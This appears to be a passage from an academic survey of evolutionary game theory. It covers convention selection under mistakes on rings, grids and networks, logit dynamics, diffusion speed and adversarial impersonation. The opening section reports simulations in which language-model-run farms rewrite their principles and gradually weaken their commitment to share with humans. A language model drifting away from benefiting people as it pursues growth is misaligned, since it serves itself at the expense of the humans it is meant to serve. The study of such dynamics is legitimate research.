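In his farming game, half the agents grow barley and half grow hops. Each is paired with a grower of the other crop and can see that partner's principles before agreeing to trade. If both agree, they make beer. Each agent then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms die each round, and the agents that invested most are the most likely to win the replacement farms, which inherit the winner's principles.

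Agents that share with everyone lose to selfish ones, because they invest less. Refusing to trade with selfish agents helps only for a while, because an agent that shares but trades with anyone does at least as well as one that enforces sharing. Enforcement can therefore disappear through drift, and selfish agents can then return. To prevent this, Chassang's strict enforcers also refuse partners who do not enforce the same rule. A few selfish agents among them find hardly anyone to trade with and die out, so strict enforcement is evolutionarily stable.

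As Foster and Young objected, that test considers only one small invasion. To see what happens under repeated mutation, suppose strict enforcers give a share s of their beer to humans and i of the N farms belong to them. Each type trades only with its own, so expected investment is

f_i = (1 − s) × i/N for enforcers and g_i = (N − i)/N for selfish farms.

When the ratios f_i/g_i are multiplied together, every number from 1 to N − 1 appears once above the line and once below it. All that remains is

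μ(all enforcers) / μ(all selfish) → (1 − s)^(N−1).

If enforcers did not share, the population would spend equal time under each type. If they give away half their beer, a population of ten farms spends about 0.2 percent of the time under enforcement, and larger populations spend even less. Enforcers must make up two thirds of the population to grow faster than selfish farms, while selfish farms need only a little over one third to grow faster than enforcers.

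This suggests that farms should share and refuse trade only when they can do so without falling behind selfish farms. Chassang's pragmatic enforcers act like selfish farms while they are in a minority. They refuse to trade with selfish farms once they make up a large enough share of the population, and start giving beer to humans only when their majority is big enough to make up for what they give away. Under his conditions on these thresholds, they never invest less on average than selfish farms. Every ratio in the product is therefore at least 1, so pragmatic enforcers hold the population at least half the time, whatever its size.

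The actual share can be much higher. Suppose ten farms follow these rules, and pragmatic enforcers refuse selfish partners once enforcers make up 50 percent of the farms. They give humans nothing until their share exceeds 70 percent, then gradually more, reaching half their beer at 90 percent. The first five ratios are 1 and the others are 1.5, 2.33, 3 and 4.5. Their product is about 47, so the pragmatic enforcers hold the population about 98 percent of the time. However, humans get nothing from the enforcers while they are in a minority.

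Chassang tested these ideas with 100 farms run by a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. Every farm in a run started with the same principles. One was to give humans at least half of the farm's beer, though pragmatic enforcers could give as little as 30 percent if their partner did not commit to sharing. In each of 100 rounds, 40 farms were replaced, each farm had a 25 percent chance of having one principle rewritten based on its recent experience, and every farm then revised its whole list. The table shows averages over ten runs.

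| Starting principles | Share of beer given to humans | Units given to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with humans | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who don't enforce | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcement | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

The ranking fits the theory. Strict enforcers gave humans a larger share than ordinary enforcers but hardly more beer, because they refused so many trades. Pragmatic enforcers gave humans the most beer, although with ten runs the evidence for their advantage in units is borderline (p-values of about 5 percent).

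In the simulations, sharing declined even under pragmatic enforcement, though it stayed higher than in the other groups throughout, whereas the theory predicts lasting stability. Chassang attributes this to the theory's assumption that selfish farms turn into enforcers as often as enforcers turn selfish, when there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it. Fudenberg and Imhof's theorem implies that such an imbalance directly changes the long-run shares. If mutations towards enforcement were a hundredth as common as mutations away from it, the 98 percent in the example would fall to about 32 percent.

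The simulated farms also changed far too often for a theory of rare mutations to describe them closely. According to the formula for strict enforcers, a lone selfish farm among 50 would have about a one in 400 million chance of taking over, so rare mutants cannot explain a decline within 100 rounds. Constant rewriting is a more likely cause. Many farms kept some commitment to humans late in the runs, but weakened it or made it conditional as they added advice on growth and seeds.

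Pragmatic enforcement also ranked first when Chassang used two other language models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-5-mini. The other two kinds of enforcement ranked less consistently. In one of two single runs with gpt-5-mini, farms that started as strict enforcers gave humans less than those that merely refused partners who didn't share.

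## Players on a ring: how local contact speeds up change

In most of the models so far, any two players are equally likely to meet. Changing a convention then requires a fixed share of the population to make mistakes, so the wait grows exponentially with population size. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) keeps the best replies and uniform mistakes of Kandori and colleagues but lets players meet only those near them. In two-action games, mistakes still select the risk-dominant equilibrium, but a large population can reach it much sooner.

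### One mistake is enough

Suppose the dormitory's rooms form a ring and each student shares files only with the two next-door neighbours, with the same payoffs as before. One student at a time, chosen at random, picks a best reply to the two neighbours, or makes a mistake with probability ε. A student whose neighbours use different computers would earn 2 by choosing the better one and 1 by choosing the worse one, so one neighbour on the better computer is enough to make it the best reply. The same holds for any risk-dominant action, which is by definition the best reply to an even mixture.

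Now suppose everyone starts on the worse computer and one student switches by mistake. This student switches back if they reconsider before either neighbour does. With probability 2/3, a neighbour reconsiders first and switches too. Each of the two then has a neighbour on the better computer, so neither goes back without a mistake. The students on either side of them switch when they reconsider, and so on around the ring. The coradius of the better convention, the number of mistakes needed to reach it, is therefore 1.

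Leaving that convention is much harder. A ring of N students has N pairs of neighbours, and as long as one pair still uses the better computer, everyone else will switch back to it. A mistake breaks up at most two pairs. A student who moves to the worse computer without a mistake breaks up no pairs, because both neighbours must already have left the better one. The radius, the number of mistakes it takes to leave, is therefore N/2, rounded up.

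| Students | Reach the better convention, everyone meets | Leave it, everyone meets | Reach it, ring | Leave it, ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| 40 | 14 | 27 | 1 | 20 |

The ring makes the better convention somewhat easier to leave, but this matters little because it is so much easier to reach.

Starting from the worse convention, the students need 3/(2ε) revisions on average before a mistake catches on, whatever the size of the ring. At a mistake rate of 0.01, that is 150 revisions. If the better computer spreads from a single starting point, it takes another N(N − 1)/2 revisions to reach everyone, or about 20 per student in a ring of 40. In a very large ring, new mistakes start other clusters while the first one is still spreading. After each student has reconsidered t times on average, the share still on the worse computer is roughly exp(−2εt²/3).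 Half the students have therefore changed after about ten revisions each at ε = 0.01 and about 32 each at ε = 0.001, whether the ring has a thousand students or a million.

The speed of change depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Weidenholzer (2010) shows in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* that if each player has k neighbours on each side, the coradius is at most k and the radius is at least N/(k + 1), so the wait is at most of order ε^(−k). With 50 neighbours on each side, the students would need 34 mistakes close together, and change would again be very slow.

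### When everyone revises at once

If all the students reconsider in the same period, the one who made the mistake switches back as both neighbours switch to the better computer. In the next period those two switch back and the students on either side of them switch over. The better computer spreads this way to every second room. In a ring with an odd number of students, the two ends of the pattern eventually meet, so two neighbours use the better computer at the same time, and it then spreads to everyone else. In an even ring, half the students end up using each computer, and all of them switch every period.

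One more mistake, by a student who was about to return to the worse computer, ends the cycle and leads everyone to the better one. The change therefore takes two mistakes in an even ring, but because the cycle continues in the meantime, the second can come much later than the first, and the wait is still of order 1/ε. Sandholm describes a faster route, in which two neighbours make a mistake in the same period. Two more players then switch in every period, so a ring of twelve has changed completely five periods later. Weidenholzer notes that the cycle cannot last if players sometimes skip a revision.

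The contrast with uniform matching is enormous, since 200 students who all met one another would wait more than 10¹⁸ periods to leave the worse convention at a mistake rate of 0.1. On a ring, with the same game and mistake rate and everyone revising at once, the expected share on the better computer is:

| Period | Share on the better computer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 4 | 56% |
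| Long run | about 89% |

The long-run share stays below 90 percent because a tenth of all choices are still mistakes.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that a ring favors the risk-dominant action. In *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), people repeatedly played a three-player coordination game. Those in fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while those who played with their neighbors around a ring eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. This comparison does not isolate the effect of contagion, though. Members of a fixed group of three respond only to one another, so they can also influence each other over time in a way that neighbors on a ring, who respond to other players too, cannot.

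### Which results survive on a ring

Local contact also weakens Bergin and Lipman's objection. In a large well-mixed population, a mistake rate of ε^a near the payoff-dominant convention reversed the selection once a was above 1.5. On a two-neighbour ring, leaving the payoff-dominant convention takes one mistake, while leaving the risk-dominant one takes N/2. To reverse the selection, a must therefore be above 5 with ten players and above 500 with a thousand. Weidenholzer credits Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi with the general argument that if an action can spread from a small cluster, the selection in a large enough population hardly depends on how mistake rates vary.

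With three actions, however, a ring and uniform matching can select different conventions. In the game with actions A, B and C from the section on the tree method, B won because mistaken plays of A in 3/8 of a sample were enough to move players from C to B. A player with two neighbours never faces such a mixture. The only possible combinations are two neighbours who play the same action, which is then the best reply, and these three:

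| Neighbours play | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Payoff to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | **6** | 2.5 |
| A and C | 3 | **5** | 4 |
| B and C | 0 | 6 | **6.5** |

One mistake is enough to start a spread from A to B, and another to start one from B to C. When everyone plays C, a mistaken B does not lead anyone else to switch. A mistaken A leads its two neighbours to switch to B, but the players beyond them keep playing C, which brings the two neighbours back to C. Weidenholzer shows that C is therefore the only stochastically stable convention on all but the smallest rings. So we can use the speed of local interaction to defend a prediction from a well-mixed population only if both models select the same convention.

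### Grids: growth by single mistakes

Ellison later studied a grid whose opposite edges join up, so that every player has four neighbours. If the students lived on such a grid, four of them in a square could keep using the better computer indefinitely. Each has two neighbours in the square and earns 4, but would earn only 2 by switching. A student next to the square has only one neighbour in it, and earns 3 from the worse computer but would earn only 2 from the better one. The square therefore does not spread by best replies alone.

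It can still grow one mistake at a time. Two mistakes at diagonally opposite corners can form the square, because the students at the other two corners then have two neighbours on the better computer. If a student next to one side of the square switches by mistake, the student beside that one also has two such neighbours and switches too. Each later mistake can add a whole row or column. On a ten-by-ten grid, this route takes 16 mistakes, but only the first two have to come close together in time. The modified coradius is therefore at most 2, and the wait is at most of order ε⁻², however large the grid is. The radius is at least the length of the grid's shorter side, so the better convention is selected if both sides are longer than 2.

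Suppose a straight border separates students using the better computer from students using the worse one. A single mistaken switch to the better computer can move the border forward by a row. A mistaken switch to the worse computer does not spread, because the students around it still have at least two neighbours using the better one.

### When an action can spread by itself

On other networks, whether best replies alone can spread an action from a small group to everyone depends on how the players' neighbourhoods overlap. Morris (2000) answers this question in *Contagion* for infinite populations in which each player has a limited number of neighbours. Suppose an action is the best reply once at least a share q of a player's neighbours choose it. The network's contagion threshold is the largest q at which the action can spread from some finite group to everyone.

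| Network | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|
| Line, two neighbours each | 1/2 |
| Square grid, four neighbours each | 1/4 |
| Square grid with diagonals, eight neighbours each | 3/8 |
| Line of groups of m players, each linked to all others in the group and to one player in each adjacent group | 1/(m + 1) |
| Hierarchy in which everyone has m subordinates | 1/(m + 1) |

The better computer has a q of 1/3, so it can spread by itself along the line and on the grid with diagonals, but not on the ordinary grid.

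Morris proves that no network has a threshold above 1/2. If q is above 1/2, each new adopter of the action has more links to adopters than to non-adopters, so every adoption reduces the number of links between the two groups. A finite group of initial adopters has finitely many links to non-adopters, so only finitely many players can join it.

Morris shows that only close-knit groups can stop contagion. He calls a group p-cohesive if at least a share p of each member's neighbours are also in the group. If p is above 1 − q, outsiders make up less than a share q of any member's neighbours, so no member will be the first to switch. The contagion threshold is the smallest p for which removing any finite set of players always leaves an infinite (1 − p)-cohesive group.

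Cohesive groups can also make change slow when there are mistakes. In the line of groups in the table, with 30 students in each group, every student has 31 neighbours and prefers the better computer once 11 of them use it. The first group to change needs 11 mistakes, and the group next to it still needs ten. The wait is of order ε⁻¹¹ regardless of the number of groups, so change can be slow even when each student meets only a small part of the population.

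### Every network, but not always alone

*Generalized risk-dominance and asymmetric dynamics* (Peski, 2010) extended Ellison's result on ½-dominant actions to all networks. Newton notes that this settled a long-open question by showing that a risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable on every network when players choose best replies and make uniform mistakes. If half of a player's neighbours are enough to make B the best reply, half are also enough for the risk-dominant action A. Any sequence of mistakes that leads from all-A to all-B therefore has a mirror image that leads from all-B to all-A with at most as many mistakes.

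The two sequences can, however, need the same number of mistakes, and then both conventions are stochastically stable. Watts and Jackson (2001), in *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games*, give the example of a star, in which one central player is linked to three others who are not linked to each other. A pair earns 3 each if both play A, 1 each if both play B, and nothing otherwise. A is risk-dominant and payoff-dominant, and it alone is stochastically stable if the four players form a circle or are all linked to one another. On the star, the three outer players copy the centre, so one mistake by the centre can move everyone from either convention to the other.

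The population still spends more time at A than at B. If one randomly chosen player revises at a time, a centre that switches from A to B by mistake goes back to A unless all three outer players revise first, which happens with probability 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4. A mistake by the centre moves the population from B to A with probability 3/4, and a mistake by any outer player does so with probability 1/2. The population is therefore nine times as likely to leave B as to leave A, and in the limit it spends 90 percent of its time at A and 10 percent at B.

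### Speaking both languages

On a fixed network, a risk-dominant action spreads because it does well against neighbours who play a mix of actions. A payoff-dominant action that is not risk-dominant can prevail if players can avoid the losses from failing to coordinate.

Sandholm discusses one such way, based on a model by Goyal and Janssen, in which players can use both actions at a cost, like people who learn a second language. In his stag-hunt game, Up earns 5 against Up and 0 against Down, while Down earns 4 against Up and 2 against Down. On a two-neighbour ring, a player between an Up-player and a Down-player earns an average of 2.5 from Up and 3 from Down. Using both actions earns 3.5 minus the cost, so it is the best reply if the cost is below 0.5. Once each neighbour either plays Up or can use both actions, the player can avoid the cost by playing only Up. Up, the efficient convention,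 then spreads around the ring and is the only stochastically stable one.

### Choosing whom to meet

Players can also avoid coordination failures by choosing their partners. In a model by Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005), players who revise choose both their action and their links, and pay a cost for each link they form. Weidenholzer works through a version in which a link benefits only the player who forms it. The following payoffs, before the cost of the link, make A risk-dominant and B payoff-dominant:

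| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Play A | 4 | 3 |
| Play B | 1 | 5 |

If links are cheap, everyone links to everyone, just as in a well-mixed population. Once a link costs more than 1, B-players would lose money on links to A-players and no longer want them. A-players keep their links to B-players until the cost passes 3.

| Cost per link | Links that players want | Share of A-players above which A pays more | Winner in a large population |
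|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All | 40% | A |
| 1.5 | All except from B to A | 44% | A |
| 2.5 | All except from B to A | 57% | B |
| 3.5 | Only to the same action | 75% | B |

The winner changes at a cost of 2, where the share in the third column is one half. A earns more when partners disagree, but this advantage matters less as the cost of links rises. At a cost of 2.5, an A-player earns only 0.5 from each link to a B-player, while a B-player avoids links to A-players and earns 2.5 from each link to another B-player. Goyal and Vega-Redondo's original model, in which both partners benefit from a link, has a different threshold but the same pattern.

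Expensive links favor the better convention but do not bring it about quickly, since a change still takes mistakes by a large share of the population. Limiting the number of links each player can form can both favor the better convention and speed up the change. Staudigl and Weidenholzer (2010), in *Constrained Interactions and Social Coordination*, find that the payoff-dominant convention is always selected if players can link to fewer than half of the population, whatever links cost.

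Suppose 100 players can form at most ten links each, at a cost of 0.5 per link. If n B-players are available as partners, a player who chooses B earns 5n + (10 − n) before costs, while one who chooses A can link to ten A-players and earn 40. Choosing B earns more once n is at least 8, so eight mistakes can overturn convention A, while overturning convention B takes 92. Without the limit on links, A would be selected instead at this cost. Eight mistakes would also be enough in a population of a million, because the number needed depends on how many partners each player can have.

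The result relies on players changing their action and their links at the same time. In Watts and Jackson's model, a link needs the consent of both players, and a player who revises can change either an action or a link, but not both. Staudigl and Weidenholzer report that the risk-dominant convention is selected in this model if link costs are low, but that both conventions are stochastically stable if link costs are high. Two players who deviate by mistake can link to each other and drop their old partners, and others can then join them one mistake at a time. This process can shift the population from either convention to the other equally easily, so even an action that is neither efficient nor risk-dominant can remain stochastically stable.

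Moving to another location is a more drastic way of changing partners. In a model by Ely that Weidenholzer reviews, players choose between two locations and care about their average payoff, not their total. If everyone is playing A at one location, a single player who moves to the empty one and plays B by mistake is enough to attract all the others, because they can earn 5 there instead of 4. In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, one B-player does not attract the others when links cost little, because players care about their total payoff and would give up too much by keeping only one good partner.

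Mobility has less effect if space is limited. Anwar showed that, with the payoffs above, players at both locations play A if neither location can hold more than 60 percent of all players. If the locations can hold more than that, one fills up with B-players, and those who cannot get in play A at the other.

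## Logit choice on any network: potential, selection and speed

On the star network, uniform mistakes left both conventions stochastically stable, although one gave three times the payoff of the other. The logit rule breaks this tie because it makes mistakes rarer when they lose more payoff. For coordination games on a network, it also gives an exact formula for the long-run share of time spent in each state, at any level of noise.

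### One function for all the players

Suppose each player chooses one action and plays the same game with every neighbour. At each step one player, chosen at random, revises. If player i would earn U_i(z) in total by choosing action z while everyone else stays put, the logit rule gives z the probability

exp(βU_i(z)) / [sum of exp(βU_i(z′)) over all actions z′].

At β = 0 the player chooses each action with equal probability, and as β grows the choice approaches a best reply. Blume introduced this rule to the study of networks in 1993, though psychologists had used similar models of choice since the 1920s.

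Let two neighbours earn 1 + α each if both play x, 1 each if both play y, and nothing if they differ, with α > 0. For any state a, define

Φ(a) = (1 + α) × (number of links between x-players) + (number of links between y-players).

A player who switches affects only their own links, and each link contributes the same amount to Φ as to that player's payoff. The switch therefore changes Φ and the player's payoff by the same amount, so Φ is a potential for the game.

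Now take two states a and b that differ only in player i's action. With N players,

P(a → b) = (1/N) × exp(βU_i(b)) / [exp(βU_i(a)) + exp(βU_i(b))].

The reverse move has the same denominator, so

P(a → b) / P(b → a) = exp(β[U_i(b) − U_i(a)]) = exp(β[Φ(b) − Φ(a)]).

If each state's share μ(a) is proportional to exp(βΦ(a)), then μ(a)P(a → b) = μ(b)P(b → a). Moves between any two states balance, a property called detailed balance, so a step leaves the shares unchanged. The process can reach every state from any other, so this is its only stationary distribution.

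For example, three students live in a row and share files only with their next-door neighbors. Matching on the better computer gives a payoff of 2 and matching on the worse one gives 1, so α = 1.

| Who uses the better computer | Potential of each state | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 | Share at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 4 | 64.8% | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| The middle student and one other (two states) | 2 | 17.6% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
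| Nobody | 2 | 8.8% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| One end student (two states) | 1 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Only the middle student, or only the two at the ends | 0 | 2.4% | 0.06% | 0.001% |

On a network with E links, all-x has a potential of (1 + α)E and all-y has a potential of E, so

μ(all x) / μ(all y) = exp(βαE).

On any connected network, every state that mixes the two actions has at least one mismatched link and a lower potential than all-x. All-x is therefore the only stochastically stable state. In this game Φ is half the players' total payoff, so the process also selects the best outcome for the group. *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games* (Paarporn, Alizadeh and Marden, 2019) points this out and uses the same potential to work out what an adversary can change.

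The ranking holds even when mistakes are frequent. Azomahou and Opolot (2014), in *Epsilon-stability and the speed of learning in network games*, call an outcome ε-stable if it has the largest long-run share under a given pattern of mistakes, however frequent they are. All-x is ε-stable at every β above zero.

The star, where matching gives 3 on A and 1 on B, shows where the extra selection comes from. Under the logit rule, the centre loses 9 by slipping when everyone plays A and 3 when everyone plays B, because it has three neighbours. Less is lost in both directions if outer players move first. An outer player can start the change from B to A by giving up 1, after which A is the centre's best reply. In the other direction, two outer players must give up 3 each and the centre another 1, for a total of 7. The difference of 6 equals α times the number of links (2 × 3). This follows because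 the losses along any path minus the losses along the same path in reverse always equal the fall in potential.

### Potential and risk dominance

The same method works for any symmetric coordination game with two actions. As before, A earns a against A and b against B, while B earns c against A and d against B. Each neighbour on A adds a − c to a player's gain from choosing A, and each neighbour on B subtracts d − b. A link therefore contributes a − c to the potential if both players choose A, d − b if both choose B, and zero if their choices differ.

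All-A has the highest potential exactly when a − c > d − b, the condition for A to be risk-dominant. Dividing payoffs by d − b turns the game into the previous one, with

α = [(a − c) − (d − b)] / (d − b).

In the stag hunt from the first section, two neighbours hunting hare add 3 to the potential and two neighbours hunting stag add 1. The hunters therefore settle on hare whatever their network looks like, even though they would all earn more hunting stag. In the long run, the probability that everyone hunts hare exceeds the probability that everyone hunts stag by a factor of exp(2β) for each link. In the students' game, maximizing potential also maximizes the total payoff, but only because mismatched students earn nothing.

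### Where the formula stops working

The derivation depends on players revising one at a time. If two players who each get 1 for matching on either action always revise together, each responds to what the other did last, so after a mismatch they tend to swap actions and mismatch again. All four states have a long-run share of 1/4 at every β, so the players fail to coordinate half the time. If they revised one at a time, the share of mismatches would fall to zero as β grew.

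*Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012) shows that simultaneous revision still satisfies detailed balance if and only if players play potential games along the links of a network. However, it changes the stationary distribution. For two students with α = 1 and β = 2, it raises the share of time they spend on different computers from 3 to 23 percent.

The better computer is still selected in the limit in this example. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2014), in *Robust stochastic stability*, find that potential maximizers remain stochastically stable under any timing of revisions in symmetric two-action games that are supermodular, meaning that an action becomes more attractive as more of the other players choose it, as in coordination games. Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, ask how far the timing and other assumptions can be relaxed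 in potential games generally. In the example with two equal actions, it is enough that each player sometimes revises alone, because a lone revision nearly always ends a mismatch.

A second limitation concerns the game itself. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer showed in 2010 that logit choice need not select potential maximizers once the potential is no longer exact. The following game has only a weighted potential, a function whose changes are proportional to each player's payoff changes, with a different factor for each player. The row player's payoff comes first:

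| | Column plays x | Column plays y |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays x | 10, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays y | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

The function V equals 50 when both play x, 39 when both play y, 24 when row plays x and column plays y, and 0 when row plays y and column plays x. When one player switches action, V changes by 5 times that player's gain if it is row and 13 times if it is column. V is highest when both play x. This equilibrium is also risk-dominant in the usual sense for games with two roles, because the product of the two players' losses from deviating is 20, compared with 9 when both play y.

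Logit choice nevertheless selects y. The column player loses 2 in payoff by leaving the x equilibrium, and row's best reply is then to follow. Either player loses 3 by leaving the y equilibrium. Multiplying column's payoffs by 2.6 would leave every best reply unchanged but make V proportional to an exact potential. The loss from leaving x would then be 5.2, and the process would select x. As in the bargaining models, the result depends on the units used to measure each side's payoffs.

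*Log-linear dynamics and local potential* extends the selection result to some games without an exact potential, using a more general kind of potential maximizer. The extension requires either the payoffs or the associated potential to be supermodular, and the paper gives an example in which the result fails without that condition.

The same issue arises on networks if players respond to their average payoff per neighbour, because the factor on Φ then depends on how many neighbours a player has. The exact formula then holds only if every player has the same number of neighbours. Newton's result about mixed revision rules still applies, so a risk-dominant convention remains stochastically stable.

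### How long it takes when mistakes are very rare

The potential also determines how long the change takes. Suppose everyone starts on y and players switch to x in some order. Once a group S has switched, the potential has fallen below its starting level by

(links between S and the rest) − α × (links within S).

Each possible order has a largest fall in potential along the way, and the barrier is the smallest of these falls. When β is large, the wait is roughly exp(β × barrier). Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, prove a version that covers every starting state, including those in which part of the network has already changed. The Ising model comes from the physics of magnets, where the potential with its sign reversed measures energy.

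The table gives the barrier for the students' computers, with α = 1. Total payoffs grow with the number of neighbours, so the last column gives the barrier divided by that number to make the networks easier to compare.

| Network | Barrier | Barrier per neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of any size, two neighbours each | 2 | 1 |
| Large square grid, four neighbours each | 6 | 1.5 |
| 10 students, all linked | 18 | 2 |
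| 20 students, all linked | 70 | 3.7 |
| 40 students, all linked | 273 | 7 |

On the ring, the first student to switch gives up two matches, and everyone else can follow at no loss. On the grid, the potential is lowest when three students have switched. A fourth can complete a square, which can then grow row by row, as under uniform mistakes, without the potential falling that low again. Montanari and Saberi show that the barrier stays bounded as the population grows on any network whose links are all short in a space of fixed dimension. Physicists call this process, in which a small cluster forms by chance and then spreads, nucleation.

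If everyone has k randomly chosen partners, by contrast, nearly all the links of a small group lead outside it, and this remains true until the group makes up a substantial share of the population. The barrier then grows in proportion to the population whenever α < k − 2, so the wait grows exponentially. If everyone has four partners, the better computer's payoff would have to be at least three times the worse one's to avoid this exponential growth.

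Networks that combine local links with a few long ones fall in between. On a grid of dimension d where the chance of a long link decreases with distance as distance^(−r), the barrier grows in proportion to the population if r < d and the advantage of x is small enough. For larger r, long links are rarer, and the innovation spreads through most of the network but is delayed at the end by small, tightly connected groups.

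Kreindler and Young (2011) observe in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* that this is the opposite of how infections spread. Long links help a disease spread because one contact can be enough to pass it on, but they slow a convention because they expose each new adopter to more people who have not changed.

### How long it takes when mistakes are merely uncommon

Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, keep the noise fixed and find that x can spread quickly on any network. Their players respond to the share s of neighbours who play x, choosing x with probability

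f(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[(2 + α)s − 1])).

They measure noise by the initial error rate ε = f(0), the chance that someone adopts x when none of their neighbours has. For students with four neighbours each and α = 1, the rule gives these chances of choosing the better computer:

| Neighbours who use it | ε = 5% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 32% | 24% |
| 2 | 81% | 91% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 99.7% |
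| 4 | 99.7% | 99.99% |

Suppose half the students already use the better computer. Since everyone has the same number of neighbours, on average half of a student's neighbours use it too, but the network determines how those users are spread across neighbourhoods. At ε = 5%, the worst case is that half the students see four users and the other half see none. Even then, a randomly chosen student adopts it with probability (99.7 + 5)/2, or 52.4 percent, so use still rises on average. When fewer students use it, the adoption probability exceeds the current share of users by a larger margin.

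Kreindler and Young use this margin to bound the waiting time. If the margin is μ at the halfway mark, a majority adopts after fewer than 0.42/μ revisions per player on average, on any network where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Here μ is 0.0236, so the bound is about 18 revisions per player, whether there are forty students or a million.

The same guarantee fails at ε = 1%. In the worst case, two thirds of the students see one user and one third see four, which gives an average adoption probability of 49.4 percent. The guarantee holds only when the error rate is above about 1.2 percent.

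The two sets of results are compatible because they describe different amounts of noise. In a large random network where each student has four partners, a student with only one partner on the better computer does better to stay on the worse one, and so switches only by mistake. At ε = 5%, this happens in about a third of such choices, which is often enough to keep use of the better computer rising everywhere at once. As noise vanishes, it almost never happens, and Montanari and Saberi measure how long the change then has to wait for a large group to switch against its interest.

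The two analyses share a threshold. If nobody has more than D neighbours and α > D − 2, one neighbour on x is enough to make x the best reply. Kreindler and Young's bound then applies at every noise level, and Montanari and Saberi's slow case for random networks does not arise. But "fast" here means only that the wait does not grow with the population. The general bound is always at least 2/ε revisions per player, or 2,000 at an error rate of 0.1 percent.

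The definitions of waiting time also differ. Kreindler and Young measure the time until half the population has adopted x, while Montanari and Saberi measure the time until everyone has. With fixed noise, a large population will rarely have every player on x at the same time.

Kreindler and Young prove that x spreads fast on networks of any shape and size if ε is at least 5% and α is above 0.83. At ε = 5% and α = 2, the wait is at most 55 revisions per player. In their example, a new communication technology is twice as good as the old one, and people review their choice once a week. If they initially choose the best reply nine times out of ten, a majority adopts the new technology in less than seven months.

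The 5 percent error rate applies only when no neighbour has adopted. The result depends on people erring far more often when the two options are nearly equal. With uniform mistakes at the same rate, a student with one user among four neighbours would adopt in 5 percent of choices instead of 32 percent, and the argument would fail. Kreindler and Young extend the argument to other smooth rules, including one based on normally distributed shocks to payoffs. It is less certain that people's mistakes follow this pattern, because the laboratory experiments described earlier gave conflicting results.

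Kreindler and Young's earlier paper studied populations in which everyone responds to everyone else. The wait grows exponentially with population size below a critical noise level and is bounded above it. For the students' computers, the critical error rate is about 4.3 percent. Above an error rate of about 12 percent, adoption is fast for any positive α. Slow change in a large, well-mixed group therefore depends on low noise as well as mixing.

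### Networks that nobody can map

When players have different numbers of neighbours, Kreindler and Young's general bound weights each adopter by their number of links. On a star, the centre alone counts as half the population. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2019) bounds the time until a given share of players, all counted equally, has adopted. The result also allows one-way influence and networks that keep changing.

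They replace the response curve with a straight line L(s) that lies on or below it and meets it at s = 1, choosing the line with the highest possible L(0). Players who followed this line would adopt x more slowly than the real ones. With probability c = 1 − L(1) + L(0), they would in effect toss a biased coin that favors x with probability p = L(0)/c. Otherwise, they would copy a random neighbour.

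Copying can spread the result of a toss in complicated ways, but the expected share of players whose action goes back to some toss grows at the same rate on every network. Arieli and colleagues combine this with a lower bound on the chance that a weighted sum of tosses reaches its average. If L(0) is positive, the expected time to reach any share q below p is at most

(7.2 / L(0)) × [1 + ln(p / (p − q))].

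With ε = 5% and α = 2, L(0) is 0.0385 and p is 0.996, so the bound for reaching half the population is about 317 revisions per player. This is much weaker than 55, but it covers far more networks. If everyone has the same number of neighbours and the population is large, the bound improves to (1/c) ln(p / (p − q)), or about 18.

The method also works when several innovations compete. If matching brings the same benefit whichever option people use, then under logit choice and many similar rules the best innovation spreads least easily when everyone who has not adopted it uses the second best. The calculation for two options therefore also covers cases with more options.

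Players can reach an equilibrium quickly without reaching the selected one. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* finds that players take longer to coordinate when the average path between two of them is longer, and checks this on twenty real networks. By that measure, coordination is slower on a ring than on a well-connected network, but the well-connected network may settle on y and stay there.

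A network that adopts x quickly can also lose it quickly. On a large star, the centre needs about 20 revisions on average to try x when ε is 5 percent, and most of the others then copy it as they revise. Arieli and colleagues show that this majority can disappear the same way, because the others can follow the centre if it switches back by mistake even once. The expected time until the majority is lost does not grow with the population on a star, but it grows exponentially on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours and L(0) is positive.

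## Adversaries in a network: how planted influence changes the selected convention

Engineers use the logit rule to coordinate machines such as sensors and wind turbines. In a coordination game where mismatched neighbours earn nothing, the rule selects the best convention on any network, but only if all the neighbours are genuine players. In *Understanding the influence of adversaries in distributed systems*, Borowski and Marden (2015) asked what an adversary could do by posing as a neighbour.

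Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017) developed the model in *Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems*. As before, two neighbours earn 1 + α each if both play x, 1 each if both play y, and nothing otherwise. The adversary, like a company selling the worse of two products, wants players to choose y. It gives some players one false neighbour each, who always plays y. A targeted player treats the false neighbour like any other, so it overestimates its payoff from y by 1.

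A false neighbour always pushes players towards y, at every noise level, whereas random mistakes push them in both directions and become rarer as β grows. Bergin and Lipman could obtain any division of time because they chose mistake rates freely, but this adversary can change the resistance of a player's switch by at most 1.

### Five players in a row

If the targets stay the same, the game still has a potential, which is the earlier Φ plus the number of targeted players who play y.

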